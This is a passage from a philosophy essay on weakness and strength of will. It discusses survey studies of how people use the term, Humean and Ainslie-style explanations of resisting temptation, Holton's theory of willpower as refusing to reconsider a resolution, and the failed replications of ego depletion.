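In both experiments each violation raised the ratings, which counts against Holton's original claim that only resolutions matter. But if Mele were right that either violation is enough, people should have been nearly as confident about Christabel and Rocky as about Newman, and they weren't. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion of weakness of will is a cluster concept. Several features each make people more willing to apply the term, and neither violation is sufficient.

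Averages near the middle of the scale may be weaker evidence for a shared cluster concept than they seem. Few people were neutral about Christabel or Rocky; most took a side, and their ratings roughly cancelled out in the average. This could happen if everyone had the same cluster concept but drew the line in a slightly different place, or if some people used "weakness of will" for akrasia and others for broken resolutions.

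Rosas, Bermúdez and Gutiérrez Cabrera's *Is a Bad Will a Weak Will?* found some support for the idea that people have different concepts of weak will. In the study, 710 students read a story about Rodrigo, who can either spend his prize money on treatment for a dying friend or let her die and inherit her savings. They also answered three questions with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people check their intuitions. Among the 227 who got at least two right, only breaking his resolution significantly affected whether Rodrigo seemed weak-willed. Among the 286 who got none right, violating his judgement had a significant effect, while breaking his resolution narrowly missed significance. Both effects were small in this second group and not very different, so the contrast between the groups is less sharp than it sounds. Still, the more reflective students seem to have used the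 term much as Holton did in 1999.

### Bad actions and bad luck

Whether people see someone as weak-willed also depends on things other than that person's judgements and resolutions. In a third experiment, May and Holton told 117 students about Phil, who resolves to stay in and read but gives in when his friends call. The reading is for either a French class or a neo-Nazi group, and the friends want either to watch a film or to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children. Phil seemed more weak-willed to the students when he went out to pick fights (averages of 5.73 and 5.52) than when he went to watch the film (5.23 and 4.89). What he had resolved to read made no significant difference.

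May and Holton suggested that Carl received low ratings because skydiving is morally neutral. This can't be the whole explanation, since watching a film is neutral too, and Phil scored 5.23 for skipping his French reading to watch one. Carl scored only 4.01 for jumping against both his judgement and his resolution. Perhaps people are reluctant to call anyone weak for jumping out of a plane, though this wouldn't explain Carl's low ratings when he stayed on the ground.

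Doucet and Turri, in *Non-Psychological Weakness of Will*, found that some people see weakness of will where nobody has broken a commitment. In one of their stories, Peter, who has committed himself never to study for a test, goes to a party, doesn't study and fails. Fourteen of 33 readers agreed that he displayed weakness of will, although they overwhelmingly denied that he had broken a commitment. In another experiment, 61 people rated how weak-willed someone was, on a scale from 1 to 9, merely for never having made a given commitment. The score was 6.46 when the missing commitment was to avoid cheating on one's partner, 5.12 when it was to avoid alcohol and 3.38 when it was to learn chess. These results give Feldman's objection some support from ordinary usage. But participants may have pictured a heavy drinker when they read about alcohol, and someone who doesn't care for drink doesn't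 need a commitment to avoid it.

The oddest result is that people's judgements of weak will depended on luck. Doucet and Turri told 101 people that Peter goes to a party the night before a test, against either his judgement or his earlier resolution. He then either gets 100% or fails with 30%. They combined people's yes-or-no answers with their confidence to give a score from −10 to 10. Peter scored 9.08 for weakness of will when he failed and 6.58 when he got 100%. His will on the night of the party was the same in both stories, so his test result should be irrelevant to how weak it was.

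This is a good reason not to let usage decide what a theory of weakness of will should be about. Surveys can show what people mean by the term, and they refuted Holton's original claim about that. He accepted the result, and in his paper with May, who did the experiments, he wrote the criticism of his own earlier claim. The distinction between breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement still holds, whichever of them people call weakness of will.

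Surveys can't settle which failure matters more either. Messerli and colleagues found signs that people consider breaking a resolution more irrational than akrasia, but they advised caution, partly because their film story produced the same pattern as their diet story, though only the diet story mentioned a plan. Even a clear result would only show what people think. A better reason to care about resolutions is that the judgement of someone trying to quit smoking may change whenever she is near a cigarette. She could give in at every party for a year, and so remain a smoker, without once acting against her judgement.

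## Explaining persistence by desires and beliefs alone

The simplest explanation of how a smoker resists a cigarette is that she wants to refuse it more than she wants to smoke it. On the *Humean account*, named after the philosopher David Hume, beliefs and desires explain everything people do intentionally, and people act on their strongest desire. (Strictly, they also allow for how likely they are to get what they want, so they may act on a weaker desire that is easier to satisfy.) Strength of will is then just one desire outweighing another.

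Explaining an action by the agent's strongest desire is informative only if we can tell how strong a desire is without seeing which one the agent acts on. Otherwise, "she acted on her strongest desire" means only that she did what she did. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton objects that defenders of the desire-and-belief account can always infer the strengths from the action afterwards, which makes for poor explanations.

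Holton also argues that the account has trouble with his smoker, who wants to quit soon more than she wants any single cigarette, but can always smoke this one and quit later. If she acts on her strongest desire each time, she will never quit. Yet people like her do sometimes quit, so a Humean has to add something to the account, and Holton considers adding a desire or some beliefs.

### Wanting to be resolute

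Suppose the smoker also wants to keep her resolutions. "Soon" sets no date, but she resolved to stop on Monday. The day is arbitrary and matters only because she chose it, but from Monday onwards she can't smoke the next cigarette without breaking her resolution. If her desire to be resolute is stronger than her craving, she will refuse it.

For a Humean, a resolution might be some combination of beliefs and desires rather than a special kind of mental state. Or it might be an act, like a promise the agent makes to herself, which leaves her believing that she has made it. In either case, it is the desire to be resolute that moves her.

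Holton objects that this desire would have to be close to a fetish. Cravings can be very strong, and most people who quit smoking seem to care more about their lungs than about being the sort of person who does what she resolved to do. But the smoker needn't value resoluteness for its own sake. As Holton points out, she may think that breaking this resolution would make it harder to keep others, including ones unrelated to smoking, and that is a sensible thing to care about.

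A sensible desire to be resolute can still be weak when a smoker who has resolved to quit has cigarettes in front of her. It is also rather easy to satisfy by cheating. She can decide that her resolution was really to stop after the holidays, then light up and still consider herself resolute.

### Believing that this cigarette matters

The other repair gives the smoker new beliefs instead of a new desire. Her desire to quit is already stronger than her desire for the cigarette, but it gives her no reason to refuse as long as she thinks she can have both. It would give her a reason if she believed two things, which Holton calls Effective and Necessary:

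- *Effective*: if I resist this cigarette, I'll give up smoking for good.
- *Necessary*: if I don't resist this cigarette, I won't give up smoking for good.

She needs both beliefs. Without Effective, she has no reason to think that refusing will help her quit, and without Necessary, she can think that smoking this cigarette will do no harm.

Someone might come to believe Effective because she had feared that she could never refuse a cigarette, and now sees that she can. She may also be unwilling to waste the suffering she has already endured. Most economists consider this irrational, but it does motivate people. She might come to believe Necessary because she feels that it is now or never, since if she can't keep this resolution, she sees little reason to think she would keep the next one.

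Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe either. Refusing the first cigarette is fairly easy, and refusing may get harder over the next few weeks, so one refusal is weak evidence that she will quit. Many smokers quit only after several failed attempts, so one failure doesn't mean that she never will.

These are good reasons not to be certain of Effective or Necessary, but the smoker may not need certainty. It may be enough for her to think that refusing tonight would improve her chances. A theory from the psychiatrist George Ainslie lets us work out by how much.

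### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie's theory is about how delay reduces the value of a reward. Economists usually assume that people discount *exponentially*, which means that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each further day of delay. Ainslie thinks that people and other animals naturally discount *hyperbolically*:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth if received immediately, V is what the delayed reward is worth now, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that.

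Let k be 1 per day. Suppose that smoking tonight is worth 60 to the smoker, and that the benefits of refusing are worth 100 but arrive tomorrow. Tonight, those benefits are worth only 100/2, or 50, to her, so she prefers to smoke. Last night, the cigarette was a day away and worth 60/2, or 30, while the benefits of refusing were two days away and worth 100/3, or 33.3, so she preferred to refuse. She has learned nothing new about cigarettes since then, and her preference has reversed only because the cigarette is closer.

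Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal of preference. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, the cigarette is worth 60 tonight against 50 for the alternative, and last night it would have been worth 30 against 25. Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, points out that people who discounted this way would not need willpower, because they would keep preferring whatever they had preferred in advance.

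Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, note that animals show the same reversals, and conclude that human culture isn't responsible for them. But Ainslie (2020), in *Willpower with and without effort*, acknowledges that when researchers analyse each adult's financial choices separately, an exponential curve fits about half of the adults better than a hyperbolic one. He thinks these people probably discounted hyperbolically as children and have learned to compensate.

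*Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) objects that Ainslie gives too much weight to discounting, partly because nonhuman animals rarely face choices that differ only in when they consume something. The smoker's choice also involves risk as well as timing, since the pleasure of the cigarette is nearly certain and the illness is only possible. Still, Ainslie's theory gives the Humean a way to measure how strong desires are before anyone acts on them, and it explains why a smoker can sincerely prefer on Sunday to refuse a cigarette she will want on Wednesday.

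### Tonight's choice as a precedent

Now suppose that the smoker faces the same choice on four successive evenings and treats tonight's choice as settling all four. This is what each option is worth to her tonight:

| Evening | Smoking | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 30 | 33.3 |
| Third evening | 20 | 25 |
| Fourth evening | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 128.3 |

Smoking has the higher value tonight, but refusing has the higher value on each later evening and in total. With only three evenings, smoking would still have the higher total, 110 to 108.3. Adding more evenings would not change the choice of an exponential discounter who preferred to smoke tonight, because the ratio between the values of the two options would be the same every evening.

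Some evidence suggests that grouping choices in this way works. Ainslie and Monterosso describe an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered college students a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Students who made a single choice for all five weeks took the larger reward more often than those who chose separately each week, whether the reward was money or food. Ainslie and Monterosso found something similar in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. All eight tolerated more delay when one choice settled three trials.

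But in these experiments one choice settled the rest, and nothing at the party settles the smoker's later choices. She could smoke "just this once" tonight and refuse on the other three evenings, which is worth 138.3, more than refusing every time. She has a reason to refuse tonight only if she doubts that she would refuse on the other evenings.

So Ainslie's theory requires something like Effective and Necessary, though the smoker need not be sure of them. Smoking is worth 10 more than refusing tonight, while refusing on all three later evenings is worth 13.3 more than smoking on all three. Refusing tonight is therefore worthwhile if it raises her chance of refusing on each later evening by more than 75 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of one refusal. Over thirty evenings, however, the later benefits add up to about 73, and a rise of about 14 points is enough. A smoker who knows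 that many people quit on their fourth attempt could reasonably believe that giving in tonight would reduce her chances by that much.

### Bratman's objection

In "Planning and Temptation", Bratman objected that tonight's choice doesn't cause the later ones. It may be a sign of what the smoker will do, but producing a sign of something doesn't bring it about, just as cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever. If the smoker will face each cigarette afresh, she can apparently have this one and decide about the others when they come.

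Ainslie replies that tonight's choice does affect the later ones, because she will remember it. Tomorrow evening she will again ask herself whether refusing is worth it, and her answer will depend partly on whether she expects to keep refusing after that. Her best evidence will be what she did tonight. If she smoked, she will be less confident that she can quit, and so will have less to gain by refusing.

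Ainslie illustrates this with a game for a lecture audience. He goes along the rows asking each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who cooperates earns ten cents for everybody, and anyone who defects earns a dollar for herself alone. He asks the players to care only about their own totals, and he stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty have played. A player who cooperates gives up ninety cents, so she comes out ahead only if her example leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Nobody has any reason to punish her for defecting, since she won't play again. But later players will take her choice as evidence of what others will do, and they may defect because of it. Ainslie thinks a person's successive selves are in much the same position as the players.

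This seems to answer the objection that the choice can't have any effect, but there is little evidence on whether the effect is large enough. In Kirby and Guastello's experiment, students who chose week by week took the larger reward more often if someone suggested that their current choice might indicate their future ones. Ainslie calls this suggestive but "hardly proof", and accepts that a critic could reasonably say that nobody has demonstrated this part of his theory. When he tried the lecture game on real audiences, social feelings affected people's choices too much for it to be a good test. He also asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people notice little about how their own willpower works, but it may also be that many of them don't treat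 their choices as precedents.

Partly because such experiments are difficult, Ainslie relies on thought experiments, including one he owes to John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that, whatever she does tonight, she will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow. Refusing a cigarette tonight then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing still seems pointless, because one more cigarette will do no harm. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is in doubt, so tonight's choice must matter to her as a precedent.

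This is persuasive about the smoker who cares only about quitting. But a smoker who wanted to be resolute might refuse even after the angel's first message, because she had said she wouldn't smoke this week and wanted to keep her word for one more evening. If some people would do this, they are not motivated only by the consequences of their choice, and the desire to be resolute explains something that bundling doesn't.

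### Adding intentions

Bratman's own explanation gives a larger role to what the agent has already decided. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. Halfway through dinner, she values a second glass more highly, just this once, but knows that she would regret drinking it and be glad afterwards if she didn't. Bratman argues that the policy and the expected regret together can make it rational for her to refuse, even if she doesn't believe that one extra glass will lead to others.

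A Humean could treat the expected regret as something she wants to avoid. The policy is harder to accommodate, because Bratman thinks that intentions, including general ones like this, are neither desires nor beliefs. The *augmented Humean account* accepts this and adds intentions to the states that can move people. It holds that people act on whichever of their desires and intentions is strongest. The smoker who resolved on Sunday to quit, when she badly wanted to, can act on that resolution on Wednesday even if the desire has faded. The resolution can move her directly, so she doesn't need a further desire to keep her resolutions.

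The source of an intention's strength is less clear. Desires are associated with feelings, and a strong craving is hard to miss, whereas an intention to post a letter has no obvious feeling. Carruthers (2025), in *Decision-Making and Goals*, argues that intentions are real and distinct from both beliefs and felt desires, but that we make all decisions by comparing options in terms of pleasure and displeasure. If so, we still need to explain how a state without feeling can compete with a craving.

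In *The Will*, Carruthers offers several explanations. Intentions are "cold", but someone who values being steadfast may feel a desire to carry out an intention when she remembers it. This is the same desire to be resolute discussed earlier, except that here she feels it only when the intention comes to mind. People also tend to feel good about progress towards a goal and bad about obstacles to it. When the smoker notices that a cigarette would wreck her plan, she feels some displeasure, which discourages her from considering the cigarette further.

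The other explanations don't depend on feelings. An active intention directs attention and memory towards whatever is relevant to carrying it out, and attending to some things suppresses others. Similarly, preparing one movement suppresses preparation for rival ones. Carruthers gives the example of a student who has to study for a test but would like to play a video game. Once he remembers that he meant to study, he starts wondering where he left the textbook and thinks less about the game.

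This supports only half of the augmented account. Carruthers agrees that intentions are a separate kind of state, but he denies that they have any strength of their own to weigh against a craving. An intention can only have more or less support from a person's values, and more or fewer of her other plans depending on it. The student's intention also does not lead him to study by outweighing his desire to play. He may barely have considered playing. If people often keep resolutions this way, comparing the strength of desires and intentions leaves out much of the explanation, even if their relative strength determines what people do when they consider both options.

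### What resisting feels like

Holton's main argument against both Humean accounts is that they misdescribe what resisting temptation feels like. If a smoker refused a cigarette just because her desire or intention to refuse was stronger, he thinks, it wouldn't feel like a struggle. But it usually does, and she seems to be actively doing something that takes effort. There are physical signs of this effort too. When experimenters ask people to control their emotions, attention or thoughts against their inclinations, their pulse and blood pressure rise. Holton concludes that there is a third factor, willpower, which the agent uses to keep her resolution.

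A Humean can reply that a desire doesn't go away when a stronger one defeats it. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that desires include an automatic urge that leads to action unless the person inhibits it, and that inhibiting it can be effortful and unpleasant. Someone having a cut stitched may want the stitches far more than she wants to pull her hand away. She has made no resolution, and it is fairly obvious which desire is stronger, but keeping her hand still takes effort and her heart may race. Similarly, the smoker may want to refuse more than she wants to smoke, and still have to work at not reaching for the packet.

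Holton allows that conflicts between desires can feel like a struggle, as when someone has to choose from a long and attractive menu. But he thinks the effort of choosing feels different from the effort of keeping a resolution, and that people regret the dish they didn't order without the shame or guilt of breaking a resolution. Ainslie thinks people who give in feel guilty because they correctly recognise that they have made their promises to themselves less credible. Choosing one dish over another does no such damage. A Humean who believes in a desire to be resolute could say, more simply, that a smoker who breaks her resolution to quit is ashamed because she has frustrated that desire.

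Holton also admits that his contrast between choosing and resisting may not hold up, since some experiments suggest that both kinds of effort have the same effects. If they do, he says, he would need a different argument against the Humean account.

Keeping a resolution may not always take effort. Ainslie distinguishes resolve from suppressing an urge, and thinks that only suppression always takes effort. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that the supposedly effortless cases are habits that earlier resolve produced. Holton would say something similar about a man who forces himself to go running at six every morning until he does it automatically and no longer needs willpower. If Massin and Gauchot are right, effort is a better mark of resolve than Ainslie thinks, but the person having stitches shows that effort isn't unique to resolve.

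The feeling of effort therefore doesn't refute the Humean account, but it does create a difficulty, because the reply depends on people inhibiting their urges, and some may be better at this than others. Two smokers could have equally strong cravings and equally strong desires to refuse, while one is much better at inhibiting the urge to smoke. The same smoker might also be worse at it after a sleepless night, even if her desires were the same. If so, the strength of her desires would not alone determine whether she smokes.

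## Willpower as a separate capacity, and the experiments on it

Holton thinks that two smokers with equally strong cravings and equally firm resolutions can differ in willpower. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he argues that what people do depends on their desires, their intentions and willpower, a separate faculty that they use to keep their resolutions. He compares it to a muscle because using it takes effort and tires it in the short run, while regular exercise strengthens it.

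Holton thinks willpower is something that a smoker trying to quit actively uses, so she can have it without using it. If willpower were just another force adding weight to her resolution, she would be like a spectator, waiting to see whether the craving won.

### Rehearsing, reconsidering and revising

Refusing a cigarette takes effort, but not the physical effort of holding back an arm that is straining towards the packet. Holton thinks the effort is mental, and that it consists mainly in refusing to reconsider the resolution. To explain this he distinguishes three things that a person can do with a resolution:

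- *Rehearsing* it is reminding oneself of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it, while leaving it in force.
- *Reconsidering* it is treating it as an open question again, which means suspending it until one has decided.
- *Revising* it is changing it.

When her friend holds out the packet, the smoker may think "I've given up", remember her cough and say no. She has only rehearsed her resolution. If she starts to wonder whether this was the right week to quit, she is reconsidering the resolution. She hasn't decided to smoke, and on a quiet morning she might well ask herself the same question and decide not to. At the party, though, the craving is likely to affect her answer, or to make her smoke before she has one. Holton compares reconsidering to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water.

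Holton's early-morning runner can keep his resolution without thinking about it, but he no longer needs willpower. The smoker does have to think about hers, because her habit is to smoke, and she can't catch herself reaching for a cigarette without having cigarettes somewhere in mind. She has to rehearse her resolution without reconsidering it, and Holton admits that rehearsing often leads to reconsidering. Even thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, unless holding out is worth much more to them than giving in.

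Trying to suppress a thought usually makes it come back, so a smoker who has resolved to quit can't just decide not to think about smoking. But Holton argues that it is easier to stop a train of thought than to keep out a single thought. People who try not to think of the number two fail immediately, but nearly everyone can avoid working out a long multiplication, because it has many steps and they can stop after any of them. Reconsidering a resolution also takes several steps, so the smoker may be able to avoid working through the case for having a cigarette even if he can't keep out the thought of one. Holton finds similar advice in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who thought the sin lay in dwelling on an evil thought, not in having it.

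Holton says he knows of no studies on this point, and the comparison with multiplication may be too favourable. Some reconsidering involves a long argument with oneself, but a smoker can also think "one won't hurt" and light a cigarette a few seconds later, with no obvious step at which to stop.

### Deciding to use willpower

If willpower is something people use, they need some motivation to use it. Holton imagines people squeezing a handgrip exerciser for as long as they can. Their hands ache more and more until they let go. They may say that they couldn't have gone on, but most of them would probably have managed a few more seconds for a large sum of money. He thinks willpower usually fails the same way. The smoker could go on refusing, but it is getting harder, so she gives in. Watson, by contrast, thinks a weak-willed person is unable to resist.

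A Humean will reply that it all comes down to desire again, since the smoker uses her willpower only if she wants to. Holton answers with another comparison. To predict how fast someone will run a mile, we need to know how much he wants to run it fast, but also what condition his body is in. In the same way, how much the smoker wants to be resolute affects how hard she tries, and her willpower affects what her trying achieves. If her willpower is strong, a fairly weak desire to be resolute may be enough to keep her resolution in place against a strong craving. (The philosopher Edmund Henden gives willpower a different role, as a source of motivation.)

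This seems right about abilities in general. Nobody becomes able to do something just by wanting to, and refusing to reconsider is not obviously an exception. But this ability might only be part of a general ability to control attention, which the smoker also uses when she reads in a noisy café. Holton turns to psychology for evidence of a more specific faculty.

### Children waiting for cookies

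The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues left children alone with a bell. A child could ring it at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came back and get two. Mischel found that children become able to wait at about four or five. By six almost all can, though some are much better at it than others.

Children were far worse at waiting when they could see the two cookies they were waiting for, and seeing the single cookie was just as bad. Mischel had expected that reminding children of the reward would help them wait. Seeing the cookies didn't make children worse at waiting if the experimenters had encouraged them to think of the cookies as unreal in some way.

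Some children quietly repeated that they were waiting for two cookies, or recited the terms of the choice aloud. But those who waited a long time mostly found something else to do. One of the most successful took a nap, and others covered their eyes, sang, made faces, picked their noses or invented games with their hands and feet.

Holton thinks these children fit his account. They occasionally rehearsed their resolution, and he thinks seeing the cookies made waiting harder because it led them to reconsider. But a Humean can explain the same results by saying that seeing a cookie makes a child want it more, and that pretending it is unreal makes her want it less. Mischel recorded how long the children waited and what they did meanwhile, but we can't tell from this whether those who rang the bell had reconsidered or had just come to want the cookie more.

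The child who took a nap is also an odd example of willpower, since sleeping takes no effort. Holton notices this, so he uses "willpower" only for effortful refusal to reconsider. He says all the children needed it at the start, but some distracted themselves so well that they could stop using it. Carruthers thinks much of what people call willpower is closer to emotional intelligence, since children succeed at these tasks by changing the situation, directing their attention elsewhere or thinking about the reward differently.

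The waiting experiments became famous largely because they seemed to predict how children would turn out. Holton, writing in 2003, called strong self-control a very good predictor of later academic and social success. In *Revisiting the marshmallow test* (2018), Watts, Duncan and Quan found weaker links in a larger and more varied group of children, especially after allowing for differences in family and early ability. Even a strong link would give Holton limited support, because it wouldn't show why children who wait do better at school. They might have more willpower, be better at distracting themselves, or have learned to trust adults who promise a second cookie.

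### The claim that self-control tires

Holton's main evidence for a separate faculty of willpower was *ego depletion*, the supposed temporary loss of self-control after a person has used it. In one experiment in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998), some people had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates. They then tried to solve puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, and gave up sooner than people who hadn't had to control what they ate. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions then did worse at anagrams.

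In *Self-Control as Limited Resource*, Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998) found similar effects with other tasks. People who had tried to control their emotional response to an upsetting film then had less stamina when squeezing a handgrip. People who had suppressed a forbidden thought gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams and had more trouble hiding their amusement.

Holton asked why keeping a resolution not to eat chocolate should weaken an unrelated resolution to keep working on a puzzle. The result makes sense if people use the same faculty for both and that faculty tires. He added that doing mathematical problems, which is hard but doesn't involve resisting an inclination, did not have this effect. And after a test of their willpower, dieters ate more while people who weren't dieting did not, so the test didn't just make everyone hungry.

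This is a good argument if the experiments are reliable. Martin Hagger and his colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means that the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 73% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

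Combining published studies can exaggerate an effect, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Small experiments make this worse, because their results vary a lot by chance and those that happen to show a large effect are the ones that get into journals. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that other researchers reanalysed Hagger's data with corrections for this bias, and the effect was no longer meaningfully different from zero. They then did a new meta-analysis with stricter criteria and unpublished studies, in which only one kind of outcome, performance on standardised tests, still showed a reliable effect.

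Statistical corrections for missing studies depend on assumptions about what is missing, so a better test is to run a large experiment and publish the result whatever it is. Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised one. Both had worked on the 2010 meta-analysis, and in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016) they acknowledged that the corrected estimate was close to zero. Their experiment, reported in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories with the same procedure and found an effect of 0.04, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15.

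### Disputes about the replications

Defenders of ego depletion said the replication had used the wrong task, which was to cross out the letter "e" in a text according to complicated rules. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in the original version people first got used to crossing out every "e", and then had to override the habit when the rules changed. The replication left out the habit-forming stage, so it may have required concentration but little self-control. Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two leading depletion researchers, had approved the procedure beforehand. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they said they had felt under pressure to suggest something quickly and had never meant to endorse the procedure as a definitive test, and they promised to run their own.

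Vohs led that test, and it is the most informative one so far. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues had experts on depletion propose suitable tasks, and asked the participating laboratories which of them would work best. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. Each laboratory used one of two procedures:

- In the letter task, everyone crossed out every "e" on one page. On the next page, half of them carried on as before while the other half had to follow new rules that depended on nearby vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen or retracing a line, and could ring a bell to stop. Two of the three figures were impossible.
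- In the writing task, people spent five minutes describing a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid any word containing an "a" or an "n". They then made estimates, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

The letter task included the habit that Dang had found missing in 2016. People also found the demanding versions harder, rating their effort and difficulty at 4.52 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.59 for the easy versions. Yet the effect on the second task was only 0.06, with a confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.14.

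Before seeing the data, Vohs and colleagues also planned to compare the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect.

Some details give the theory's defenders a little support. The team's exclusion rules removed 30% of the participants, more than it had expected. When it put them back, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. In the letter task, depleted people spent slightly but significantly less time on the impossible figures (*d* = 0.15). In analyses the team hadn't planned, the effect was larger among people who said they were more tired. On the other hand, the difference in felt effort between the hard and easy versions was far larger for avoiding "a" and "n" than for following the new rules about "e", yet avoiding "a" and "n" had almost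 no effect on people's estimates (0.01). If effort drains a common supply, one would expect a larger effect there, unless guessing how many seeds a watermelon has needs hardly any self-control, which is possible.

A smaller project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), found a positive result. Twelve laboratories gave 1,775 people the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The laboratories then measured how well participants could look away from a target that suddenly appeared on a screen. The effect size was 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have been responding at random.

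| Study | Sample | Effect (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* | 83 published studies | 0.62 | Yes |
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 | No |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 laboratories, 1,775 people | 0.10 | Yes |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 0.06 | No |

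The three large projects agree more closely than the last column suggests, because an effect of 0.10 lies inside the confidence intervals of both projects that found no significant effect. So brief laboratory tasks probably deplete self-control very little, if at all, and the estimate that impressed Holton was several times too large.

Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory test doesn't settle the matter. Baumeister and his colleagues, in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), described the replicability of ego depletion as "now well established". They emphasized newer experiments with longer and stronger tasks, which are more certain to tire people. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) describes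 mixed evidence. Multi-laboratory replications failed and estimates corrected for bias were negligible, but other preregistered experiments found significant effects, though smaller than expected. Some applied research assumes the theory. *Illegitimate tasks and quiet quitting*, for example, uses it to explain why employees given unreasonable tasks stop doing more than the minimum.

Longer tasks may well have larger effects, as most people who have worked a twelve-hour shift would expect. But a person who is worse at everything after twelve hours is just tired, and Holton needed an effect specific to resisting inclinations. The theory also became famous through experiments with short tasks, and Vohs and colleagues chose theirs partly because they were common in the published research.

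It is also unclear what the resource is. Some researchers proposed glucose, but *Attentional and Motivational Mechanisms of Self Control* objects that mental effort uses little of the glucose available in the brain, and that other researchers failed to reproduce the relevant findings. *Self-control and limited willpower* keeps the link with glucose but holds that people conserve their energy rather than run out of it. Similarly, people let go of Holton's handgrip before their muscles fail. This account makes the theory harder to distinguish from a Humean one, because someone who could resist but is saving her strength may simply be less motivated to resist.

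### What Holton's theory loses

Without a reliable depletion effect, Holton loses support for his claim that using willpower soon tires it, and for much of his comparison with a muscle. He also loses some of his evidence that practice strengthens willpower. In the research he cites, people who had done exercises such as working on their posture showed less depletion afterwards, but if there is little depletion to begin with, it is unclear what the exercises reduced. Holton had already noted that practice improved these people's stamina but not the power of their wills, and that they might just have become more confident.

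Holton's argument that a single faculty serves unrelated resolutions is also much weaker, but he had a second version that doesn't depend on depletion. Reformed alcoholics are far more likely to relapse when depressed, anxious or tired, and these states seem to make it harder to keep resolutions of every kind, including those about smoking, exercise and daytime television. Holton thinks it is simpler to say that these states weaken the one ability people use to resist their desires to drink, smoke and watch television than to say that they strengthen each desire separately.

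A Humean has a simple explanation too, at least for depression. A depressed person may care less about her future, and since most of her resolutions are for the sake of her future, this one change in her desires would make them all harder to keep. Holton's explanation fits tiredness better, because people don't obviously care less about their health when they are tired.

The claim that willpower works by blocking reconsideration never depended on ego depletion. Holton says in a footnote that the depletion experiments are evidence for a faculty of willpower but not for this account of how it works. One of the experiments seemed to be evidence against the account. Baumeister and his colleagues found that making a meaningful personal choice reduced persistence as much as resisting chocolate did, although someone choosing for the first time has no resolution to protect. Holton replied that the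 experimenters had put participants under moral pressure, which might have depleted them. He also said that if all decisions cause depletion, perhaps all decisions involve refusing to reconsider. The second reply is too easy, because it would let him count almost any result as support. If the depletion effect is close to zero, he no longer needs either reply.

The failed replications don't rule out willpower either, because a capacity can be real without tiring quickly. Hearing is a capacity distinct from the desire to notice sounds, yet people can listen to music all afternoon without hearing noticeably worse. The participants in these experiments were also mostly following instructions about letters and puzzles. Few of them can have resolved beforehand to avoid the letter "n", or felt much temptation to use it. Holton's theory is about people who make a resolution because they expect to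 want to break it, so the large replications provide little evidence about them.

### Avoiding temptation

Other critics accept that willpower exists but argue that it has little effect. They point to the finding that people who score high on self-control questionnaires mostly report facing less temptation. IAI's *New Year's resolutions and the myth of self-control*, a philosophy essay for a general audience, concludes that the most self-controlled people arrange their surroundings so that temptations don't arise. It cites studies in which about 60% of people had broken their New Year's resolutions after six months, and about 80% after two years.

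*Beyond Resistance* (2026) mentions a study in which people with high self-control scores ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required self-control. It also raises the possibility that such people are good at indulging desires that conflict little with their goals. For example, someone who has a slice of cake on a day when it doesn't matter may have nothing to resist. The paper reanalysed reports from 559 people's daily lives to investigate this possibility.

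If this is right, a smoker who wants to quit would usually do better to skip the party than to go and rely on willpower. But people who avoid temptation may still have strong willpower. A woman who never keeps cigarettes in the house may be very good at refusing them, even if she seldom has to.

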